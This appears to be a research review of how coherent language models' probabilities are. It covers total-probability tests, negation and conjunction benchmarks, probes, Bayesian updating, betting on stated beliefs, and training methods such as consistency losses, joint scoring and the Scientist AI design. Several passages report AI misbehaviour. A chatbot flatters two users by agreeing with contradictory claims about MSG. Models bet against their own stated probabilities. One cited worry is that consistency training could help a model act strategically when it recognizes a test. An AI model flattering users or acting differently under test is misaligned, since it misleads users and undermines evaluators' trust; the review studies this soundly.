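None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. Their errors followed a pattern that psychologists had found in people. If a formula adds as many probabilities as it subtracts, the errors roughly cancel. The formula above adds two probabilities and subtracts one, and the result tends to be too high. If a formula adds two more probabilities than it subtracts, the excess is about twice as large.

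One explanation of the human pattern is the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, someone judging the chance of rain calls a few days to mind and counts the rainy ones. Because the sample is small, they move their estimate toward the middle of the scale. Their average judgment is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\theta$ is the underlying probability, $N$ the number of days they think of and $\beta$ the strength of the pull toward the middle. With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, this is $0.8\,\theta+0.1$. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain and 0.7 for rain or cold. The person's judgments are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, and the first two add up to 0.76 instead of 0.66. A rival theory, in which people miscount some of their samples, predicts much the same pattern, and the models' answers fit both.

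Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-word prediction produces these errors. To predict a text well, a model has to infer facts the text doesn't state, so a probability it gives may also be a compromise between evidence and a prior guess. But the errors could also come from post-training, in the case of the GPT models, or from human estimates in any of the models' training text. A model that always answered 0.5 would make errors of this kind too.

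### The total-probability test

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests a relation that requires a model to infer information it hasn't been given. In one question, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model receives some of the sources' track records, but has to infer whether the Gazette, a newspaper that reports the plant will stay open, is careful.

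The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is the average of these two, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

In general, if $z$ stands for each possible state of the hidden fact,

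$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. The right-hand side, calculated from the model's own answers, gives an indirect estimate $D$. The residual is the difference between the direct answer and this estimate in log-odds:

$$r=\ln\frac{\hat P(X)}{1-\hat P(X)}-\ln\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

If a model answers 0.40 directly but its other answers imply 0.307, the residual is 0.41 in log-odds. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so the difference between 1% and 2% counts about as much as the difference between 33% and 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

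A large residual may only mean that the model's answers vary with the wording. Potash therefore asked some questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 average out to zero, which suggests noise. Residuals of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 suggest an inconsistency that lasts whatever the wording. Three noisy residuals rarely average exactly zero, so Potash subtracts the amount that noise would leave:

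$$(\text{lasting residual})^2=\frac1n\sum_i\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for question $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings.

| Model | Average residual | Lasting residual | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
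| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The two best models' direct answers differed from their indirect estimates by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's was mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's remained under every wording. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions but far off on a few, and these few count heavily in its lasting residual, which gives large errors extra weight.

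The averages come from only 90 items, and the lasting residuals from 83 comparisons. The lasting residual was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Opus's estimate of 0.00 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.14, so the test can't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT.

When a question gave every number and required only a short calculation, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. These questions are a weak test of a model's beliefs, because correct answers are always coherent. The residuals were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was described in words such as "usually". Gemini averaged 0.64 on these claims, and Haiku averaged 0.80. Vague wording alone doesn't explain these residuals, because the same two models averaged 0.075 and 0.110 on machine faults described in similarly vague words.

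The models' lasting errors varied from question to question. Their slight overall tendencies also differed: Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were usually higher than their indirect estimates, while Gemini's were usually lower. Potash concludes that the errors probably come from how developers trained each model rather than from a shortcut all the models share.

A few items also tested causal reasoning. In one, technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from a better production line, which made slow charging look more effective than it was. DeepSeek put the probability that a battery would last if someone imposed slow charging on it at 0.6735, exactly the share of slow-charged batteries that did last. Its own answers to the other questions implied the correct figure, 0.605.

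### Reasoning length and error

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many other ways. Comparing the three wordings of the same question is fairer, because the model and the difficulty stay the same. For all seven models, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce clearly more or less coherent answers. This doesn't conflict with Gu and Chen's finding that reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini more consistent than it was without reasoning, because all seven models reasoned before answering.

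Direct answers tended to be less accurate on questions where a model's probabilities were less coherent. Within every model, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62. The error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this link is mechanical. If two estimates of the same probability are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth:

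$$|r|\le|\text{error of the direct answer}|+|\text{error of }D|.$$

But the residual doesn't show which of the two estimates is wrong. On questions where a model's answers were incoherent, the indirect estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Over all questions, no model's indirect estimate was closer more than 49% of the time, so breaking a question into parts doesn't reliably improve the answer.

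A small residual also doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34, about four times its average residual. Some of that error came from questions where "usually" stood for a hidden number that the model could only guess.

### Negation, conjunction and stronger evidence

Models can also break simpler rules. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. The two should add up to 100%. The average total was 4.2 to 16.6 percentage points too high for 14 models, but 5.1 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the error disappeared.

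Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but their formula can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% has the same total as one that gives success 50% and failure 70%. The results are better read as a measure of incoherence. They also don't fit the Bayesian Sampler, because moving both probabilities toward the middle leaves their total unchanged.

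Five of the models took two further tests. The conjunction test checks that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The dose-response test gives a model increasingly strong evidence and checks that its probability moves steadily in the right direction. For instance, a student's chance of passing shouldn't fall as the scenario describes more preparation.

| Model | Conjunction violations | Dose-response violations |
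|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

These figures are for English. In other languages, up to 47% of dose-response comparisons went in the wrong direction. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects one-step rules more easily than multi-step reasoning. But even a coherent model could get some dose-response comparisons wrong if it interpreted the evidence differently from the researchers, or if random variation reversed the order of two steps that differ only slightly.

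How a probability is read from a model can matter as much as the rule being tested. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a typed-decision model that returns a probability instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels. For example, one sentence could follow from another, contradict it or do neither. They asked whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not.

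| Source of the probability | Average distance of the total from 1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's own output | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, stated in text | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen, from its first token | 0.293 | 41.7% |

The last row uses the probabilities that Qwen gave to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for both a statement and its negation. Misreading "not" can't fully explain this, because Qwen also gave "yes" too little probability when the question listed the two other labels instead of using "not".

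Jev wasn't coherent either. Its errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated answers would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. The Bayesian Sampler predicts a total above 1 for three options, since moving each probability toward 0.5 raises their sum, but it doesn't predict the errors in Qwen's first-token probabilities. More capable models may do better on negation. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposite answers added up to almost exactly 1.

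### Consistency checks on forecasts

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because they can reveal a mistake before anyone knows the outcome. If a model gives a bridge a 30% chance of opening by the end of 2028 and a 20% chance of opening by the end of 2029, at least one number is wrong. A trader could sell a bet on the first date for 0.30, buy one on the second for 0.20, and gain at least 0.10 whatever happened.

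Potash cites work by Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) that applies de Finetti's criterion by scoring language models' forecasts on such opportunities for profit. Li and colleagues describe an audit that measured the guaranteed loss across 4,749 groups of related questions, which were not specifically forecasts. The loss was 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open language models not tuned for the task.

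### Probabilities read from internal activity

Tests of models' internal activity seem to give a much worse result. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 instruction-tuned models to give each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. "Neither" covered statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.

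For each pair of statements $P$ and $x$, the researchers probed $P$, $x$ and the sentence "Given x, P". Each statement has three possible states, so each pair has nine combinations. The probed probabilities are coherent if a single joint distribution over those combinations could produce them all. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of pairs met this standard exactly.

The standard is very strict. In the researchers' logic, "Given x, P" can be false only when $P$ is false, so it can't be more likely to be false than $P$. If a probe gives "Surat is in India" a 0.001 probability of being false and gives "Given x, Surat is in India" 0.002, the pair fails, although the difference is negligible. The researchers chose statements $P$ that the models believed, so the limit was often close to zero and easy to exceed.

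Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how much the probabilities would have to change to become coherent. For a typical model, the change was 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for definitions of words. These distances aren't directly comparable with Potash's residuals, because the two studies test different rules, but they are similar in size to the residuals of 1.5 and 1.9 points for the best models in Potash's study. The median residuals for those models were 0.3 and 0.5 points, so at least half of their answers would also fail an exact test.

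Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the difference between testing whether the probabilities fit together exactly and measuring how far off they are. The numbers also come from different processes. Models tend to state round figures, which can easily add up to exactly 1, as 0.7 and 0.3 do. A model can also calculate before it answers, so its stated probabilities may be coherent because it applied the rules at that moment, not because its beliefs were already coherent. A probe reads each sentence separately, without any written reasoning beforehand, and returns an unrounded number.

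The probe can also make a model look more or less coherent than it is. Dies and colleagues trained their probe on labeled examples, including conditional sentences whose labels already followed the logic they were testing. A simpler type of probe gave less coherent results. They also checked one pair of statements at a time, and each pair could be coherent even if no joint distribution fitted all the pairs.

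### Updating beliefs

A coherent model should also change its probabilities correctly when it receives new evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this on patients' records. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and read its probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and read the probability again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not.

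Bayes' rule determines what the second probability should be. If a model starts at 0.4 and considers the new measurements three times as likely with diabetes as without it, its new probability should be

$$\frac{3\times0.4}{3\times0.4+1\times0.6}=0.67.$$

The most consistent of the seven models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, typically differed from the calculated answer by about 24 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by about 50. The likelihood of a whole set of measurements is hard to estimate, so errors in those estimates could explain part of the difference. But they can't explain why, for every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the real diagnosis less accurately than the first, despite being based on more information.

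Pal and colleagues read these probabilities from a single answer token, the method by which Qwen appeared least coherent in Li and colleagues' work. Stated probabilities might have been more coherent, but the models often refused to give them for medical questions.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports more favorable results. It measured the correlation between models' updates and those required by Bayes' rule, and found higher correlations in larger and more capable models from five families. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the updates were the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score.

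Another test checks whether a model's current probability equals the average of its possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely it considers each outcome. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Suppose a model gives a coin a 0.6 chance of landing heads. If it would raise this to 0.70 for the next flip after seeing heads and lower it to 0.45 after seeing tails, the average is $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.45=0.60$, so the property holds. If the average were higher, the model's own probabilities would imply an expected increase, and its current probability should already be higher. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models violated this property in controlled experiments.

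### Acting on stated beliefs

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their probabilities. They asked models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's odds and told them to bet according to their beliefs. A model that gives an event 60% should bet on it when the market gives it 50%. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favored, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

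Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they seem to have understood the task. Seeing the market's odds might reasonably have moved their beliefs toward those odds, but that should have led them to bet less, not to bet on the opposite side. Each model also bet largely the same way under two different goals for its winnings, so its bets were fairly consistent with each other but not with the probabilities.

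When users challenged their answers, models' behavior also matched their confidence only partly. A consistent model would defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model always did this, GPT-4o scored 0.836 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.436.

The probability a model assigns to an event such as rain shouldn't depend on how bad it would be to get wet. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that mentioning payoffs changed their beliefs by much more than sampling noise would explain.

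These results seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that the best models' stated probabilities predicted their other responses well. Differences in capability may partly explain the conflict, because weaker models did much worse in Smolin and Wilder's experiments too. Betting against a market also requires the extra step of comparing the model's own probability with the market's.

A model's actions could match its beliefs even if those beliefs were incoherent, though. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, someone can sincerely hold inconsistent probabilities. A model that gave both rain and no rain a 60% chance, and bet on both at those odds, would be acting on its beliefs but would lose money whether or not it rained.

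### The same models before and after post-training

Nearly all these results come from post-trained models. The best evidence about prediction training itself comes from comparing such models with their pretrained versions, which Cho and Koshiyama did for 11 pairs. The table shows how far, on average, the probabilities of success and failure together exceeded 100%, in percentage points.

| Model | Pretrained | After post-training |
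|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training moved the average total closer to 100% in five pairs and further away in six. It lowered the total in every Qwen model and raised it in every Llama model, so its effect seems to depend on the developer's method. An average total near 100% doesn't show that a model is coherent, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Pretrained models also often fail to answer in the requested format. Only 58 to 63% of the answers from the two larger pretrained Llama models were usable, and only 11% of those from Mistral.

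Probes avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to follow instructions. Dies and colleagues repeated their analysis on the pretrained versions of all 12 models and found them nearly as coherent as the tuned ones. This is the most direct evidence here that prediction training can produce approximately coherent internal probabilities, although the probe's own training may account for some of the coherence.

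The researchers also measured how stable each belief was, or how often the model still held it when they put another statement that the model didn't reject in front of it. In 28 of 36 comparisons, beliefs that a model held both before and after tuning were more stable afterward. In the tuned models, less stable beliefs tended to shift more when a user expressed doubt, but most of the individual differences were too uncertain to be strong evidence. The link was weaker in the pretrained models, perhaps because they had never learned to take part in a conversation.

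An older comparison, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), also found little difference in logical coherence between instruction-tuned Mistral models and their pretrained versions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) instead studied whether coherent answers are also truthful. Its results suggest that training for helpful chat weakens the link between coherence and truthfulness, and that training for reasoning partly restores it.

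Post-training can also widen the gap between the probabilities a model describes and those it acts on. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that the random choices of one model, OLMo-2, strayed further from the requested distribution after every stage of post-training. Further pretraining without instructions did not have this effect in another model, which suggests that the cause is instruction tuning rather than additional training.

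Most comparisons can't identify the cause so precisely. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that a pretrained Llama model and its tuned version differ in instruction tuning, human feedback, safety filtering and format, and that Meta doesn't release the versions in between. Running Potash's test on OLMo-2 after each training stage would help separate these effects, if researchers could phrase the questions as text for the pretrained version to continue.

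## Training that rewards consistency directly

None of the five prediction objectives compares a model's answer to one question with its answer to another. Researchers can add a term that makes this comparison, or correct the answers afterward. Both approaches make answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Correcting answers afterward

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built an early system, *BeliefBank*, that left a question-answering model unchanged and stored its yes-or-no answers, along with its confidence in each. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A program called a constraint solver then searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Reversing an answer added a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule added a fixed penalty.

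Suppose the model is 90% confident that a swallow is a bird and 60% confident that it is a fish. Keeping both answers breaks the rule that no bird is a fish and carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.9 for reversing "bird" and 0.6 for reversing "fish", so the solver reverses "fish".

On 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, the solver raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy also rose, from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods. But people had checked the rules, so some of the gain in accuracy came from true information in the rules rather than from consistency.

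The solver could also change a correct answer to a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked these traits to cats, and together they outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a cat. The solver changed the first answer to say that a rat is a cat, which made the answers more consistent but less accurate.

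### Turning a rule into a loss

A solver has to run every time someone asks a question. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead train the model to obey the rules. One of their examples is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Let $p_A$ be the model's probability that a daffodil is a flower and $p_B$ its probability that a daffodil is mortal. The rule fails only if the first claim is true and the second is false, so the loss is

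$$-\ln\big(1-p_A(1-p_B)\big).$$

If $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.4$, the rule fails with probability $0.9\times0.6=0.54$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.46$, or 0.78. Raising $p_B$ to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.20, but so does lowering $p_A$ to 0.3. The model can therefore satisfy the rule equally well by assigning more probability to daffodils being mortal or less to their being flowers.

Calanzone and colleagues therefore also use known facts. If the data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the loss becomes $-\ln(p_A\,p_B)$, because both claims must then be true. Raising $p_B$ to 0.8 lowers this loss from 1.02 to 0.33, but lowering $p_A$ to 0.3 now raises it from 1.02 to 2.12.

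Both formulas multiply probabilities as if the claims were independent, and Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias what a model learns. For example, someone who is sure that the claims are either both true or both false might give each a probability of 0.5. These beliefs are coherent and leave no chance of breaking the rule, but the first formula still gives a loss of 0.29, which pushes models toward certainty as well as consistency.

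### What happened on new facts

In their first experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained a small question-answering model on facts about seven entities from BeliefBank and tested it on 85 others. The training facts each appeared as the "if" part of some rule. Training with the consistency loss raised the model's F1 score on facts that follow from the rules from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1, while ordinary training on the same facts lowered it to 0.01. About 90% of the facts in the data are false, and the model given ordinary training learned to answer "false" to nearly everything.

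The advantage disappeared when the model could learn most of the facts directly. With 75% of the training facts, both methods scored 0.99 on the facts that follow from the rules.

A second experiment compared different rules on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The last two columns show how often the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and how often it accepted the implications of a claim it had accepted.

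| Training | Accuracy on facts (F1) | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Facts only, ordinary loss | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication rule, with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both rules, with known facts | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Training on implications made the model almost perfectly accurate, yet it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on negation made it worse at implication. So the model learned the particular rules in the loss rather than consistency in general. Training on both rules gave the best balance, though it left the model somewhat less accurate than training on implication alone. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 52.3 to 62.2, though Calanzone and colleagues consider its fluency unharmed.

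The benefits carried over only partly to new categories. After training on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, the model's F1 score on 432 more specific things rose from 0.21 to 0.72. Its consistency improved on negation and implication but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on reversed implications (from "not B" to "not A").

### Training a model on its own text

Both methods need someone to write the rules. Betz and Richardson tried to do without such rules in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), using the same artificial language of rankings as in their simulated societies. They trained models from scratch on consistent texts, then had each model write new texts expressing its current beliefs and trained it further on those.

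The pretrained models were neither probabilistically coherent nor logically consistent, even though their training texts were. Self-training gradually improved both coherence and consistency. When the models were given a new fact, continued self-training also updated related beliefs, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without self-training, the models didn't keep their beliefs coherent as they learned.

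The model in this experiment is still trained on word prediction, and only the data change. One plausible explanation is that a model's sentences agree more within a text than across separate prompts, because each sentence depends on the ones before it. Training on such texts could then make the model's answers to separate prompts agree more too. But a model's own writing contains no new observations, so self-training can correct a mistake only if it conflicts with something else the model believes. Even then, the model may keep the wrong belief and drop the right one.

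Betz and Richardson conclude that word prediction can produce rational belief. Their results support this for a tiny language with one kind of relation, where coherence is much easier to achieve than in English.

### A penalty based on de Finetti's bets

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a penalty that covers all the laws of probability at once. A program generates a set of claims whose logical relations it knows and asks the model for the probability of each. It then calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model at those probabilities:

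$$L=\max_b\,\min_\omega\,\sum_i b_i\big(1_i(\omega)-p_i\big),\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\le 1.$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for claim $i$, and $1_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the claim is true in situation $\omega$ and 0 if it is false. The stake $b_i$ is positive for a bet on the claim and negative for a bet against it. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit bounded.

In the daffodil example, the bettor stakes 0.5 on "mortal" at a price of 0.4 and 0.5 against "flower" at a price of 0.9. The profit is $0.5\times0.6-0.5\times0.1=0.25$ if both claims are true, 0.25 if both are false, and 0.75 if only "mortal" is true. The bettor is sure to make at least 0.25, so the penalty is 0.25. The table compares this penalty with the two losses from Calanzone and colleagues.

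| Probability of "flower" | Probability of "mortal" | Rule loss | Rule loss, "flower" known | De Finetti penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0 |

The de Finetti penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, so unlike the rule losses it doesn't penalize a model for giving intermediate probabilities. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can show they are incoherent. Ordinary consistency checks can't guarantee this, because each covers only a few selected rules.

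Andrews reports no training run, so the paper doesn't show how well the penalty works in practice. A model could also get a penalty of zero by ignoring everything it knew and giving every possible situation the same probability, so Andrews proposes adding the penalty to other training signals. Andrews also recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it is unclear whether answers in different roles should agree.

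Coherence can also improve when training doesn't reward it. In 2025 work cited by Andrews, Chandak and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on how its forecasts turned out. After training, its forecasts offered bettors fewer opportunities for guaranteed profit.

### Scoring several answers together

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models arise because developers specify and score behavior one output at a time. In their main example, one user asks a chatbot to confirm that the flavoring MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and the chatbot agrees with both. A rater who reads only one of the conversations might approve of the answer, because seeing the contradiction requires comparing the two.

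They propose adding a term that scores related answers together:

$$\max_\theta\Big[\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training objective, written so that higher is better. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose raters give each flattering answer about MSG a score of 1 and each honest answer 0.8. Under ordinary scoring, the flattering pair gets 2 and the honest pair gets 1.6. With $\lambda=1$, the flattering pair drops to 1 because its answers are inconsistent, so the honest pair scores higher.

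The same framework covers paraphrases, the reversal curse and a model's descriptions of its own behavior. Developers could enforce consistency by discarding inconsistent answers when the model is in use, rewarding consistent ones during training, or training the model on a consistent set of its own answers.

The argument that separate scoring is the root problem is somewhat overstated. In the MSG example, a rater who knew the facts would have marked down at least one answer without seeing the other, so rewarding agreement is partly to blame. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge from separate scoring, with enough data and a flexible enough model. The best current models are already within two percentage points of coherence on average in the total-probability test, though their developers may have rewarded consistency in some way. Joint scoring has a clearer advantage on questions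 that raters can't answer, where a contradiction may be the only visible sign of a mistake.

Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says little of use. They suggest combining consistency with rewards for helpfulness, or limiting how far training can move the model from its earlier behavior. A more speculative worry is that consistency training might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it behave strategically when it recognizes a test.

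### Scientist AI

The methods so far add consistency to an existing model. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build consistency into the training target from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, whose predictor would estimate whether claims are true rather than predict what people would write.

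The first step is to convert training text into records of who said what. A flat-earth website's false statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a true record that the website made this statement in a given year. Statements are recorded directly as facts only if they come from measurements, completed computations or proofs. Any other assertion becomes a separate claim whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

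The predictor's target is a single Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior distribution over ways the world might work, $D_n$ is the collection of $n$ records, and $y$ is the claim in question, given $x$. To explain a record, a second component called the Explainer proposes claims that might have caused it. These must include the claim that the source asserted, so training gives the predictor practice in judging that claim as well as the fact that someone made it.

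This would remove the conflict in the example of the two ghost forums. Suppose a ghost hunter would post that an old house is haunted with probability 0.9 if it had a ghost and 0.8 if it didn't. If the prior probability of a ghost is 1%, one such post raises it only to

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.8}\approx1.1\%.$$

The share of posts that mention a ghost no longer determines the answer. Because all the answers come from one distribution, the probability that this house has a ghost can't exceed the probability that ghosts exist. This applies to the ideal posterior, but Bengio and colleagues say that a real predictor will never be exactly coherent.

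### Proofs, assumptions and missing parts

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, then cases where the predictor is confident and the posterior isn't become vanishingly rare. This result follows almost directly from assuming convergence. They also prove that the posterior has no built-in preference among future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent.

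Their main theorem concerns safety. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a safeguard that withholds risky predictions. They group predictors by training loss and prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss group before training, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument's strength depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to be dangerous and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions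 on the world. But they can't calculate either number directly.

The case for accuracy also assumes that the prior includes a correct model of the world, that the data are informative enough to identify it, and that the predictor interprets claims as people intend them. Even a perfect posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. "Honest" in the title means that a prediction reflects the evidence and not the prediction's likely effects, so an honest predictor can still be mistaken.

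Much of the system existed only as a specification when the paper appeared in July 2026. The paper lists requirements for the program that converts text into records but gives no finished algorithm. It sketches a training objective without showing that the objective meets the formal conditions. It reports no experiments. Developers couldn't simply adapt an existing chatbot, because the design doesn't start from a pretrained language model.

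### Consistently wrong

The main objection to rewarding consistency is that a false set of beliefs can be as consistent as a true one. Research on probes shows how serious this is. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find what a model treats as true without telling the probe any answers. They turned each question into two statements, one for each possible answer, and trained a probe on the model's internal activity to minimize

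$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's probabilities for the two statements. The first term is zero if they add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of always answering 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. So truth, or something close to it, was often one of the properties that satisfied the constraint. But a probe that reversed every answer would have had the same loss, at least when its two probabilities added up to 1.

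Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that truth isn't the only property that fits. For example, a probe that gives 1 to the more popular answer and 0 to the other has zero loss, even on questions where most people are wrong, so a low loss can't show that a probe has found truth.

Adding more kinds of logical rule excludes some of these alternatives. Reversing every answer would violate rules about implication, because "spaniel" implies "dog" but "not a spaniel" doesn't imply "not a dog". Majority opinion can also be inconsistent, since majorities can accept three claims that can't all be true, as in the museum example. But logical rules can't exclude false beliefs that all fit together, such as those of a careful flat-earther. Models trained on a consistent false rule in mathematics showed no general tendency to reject it.

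### Anchoring beliefs to known facts

Defenders answer that training can fix some answers as well as reward consistency, and consistency then limits what the other answers can be. For example, there are eight ways to mark the three claims that Rex is a spaniel, that Rex is a dog and that Rex is an animal as true or false, but only four are consistent with spaniels being dogs and dogs being animals. Training the model to answer that Rex is a dog leaves two of these, and training it to answer that Rex is a spaniel leaves one.

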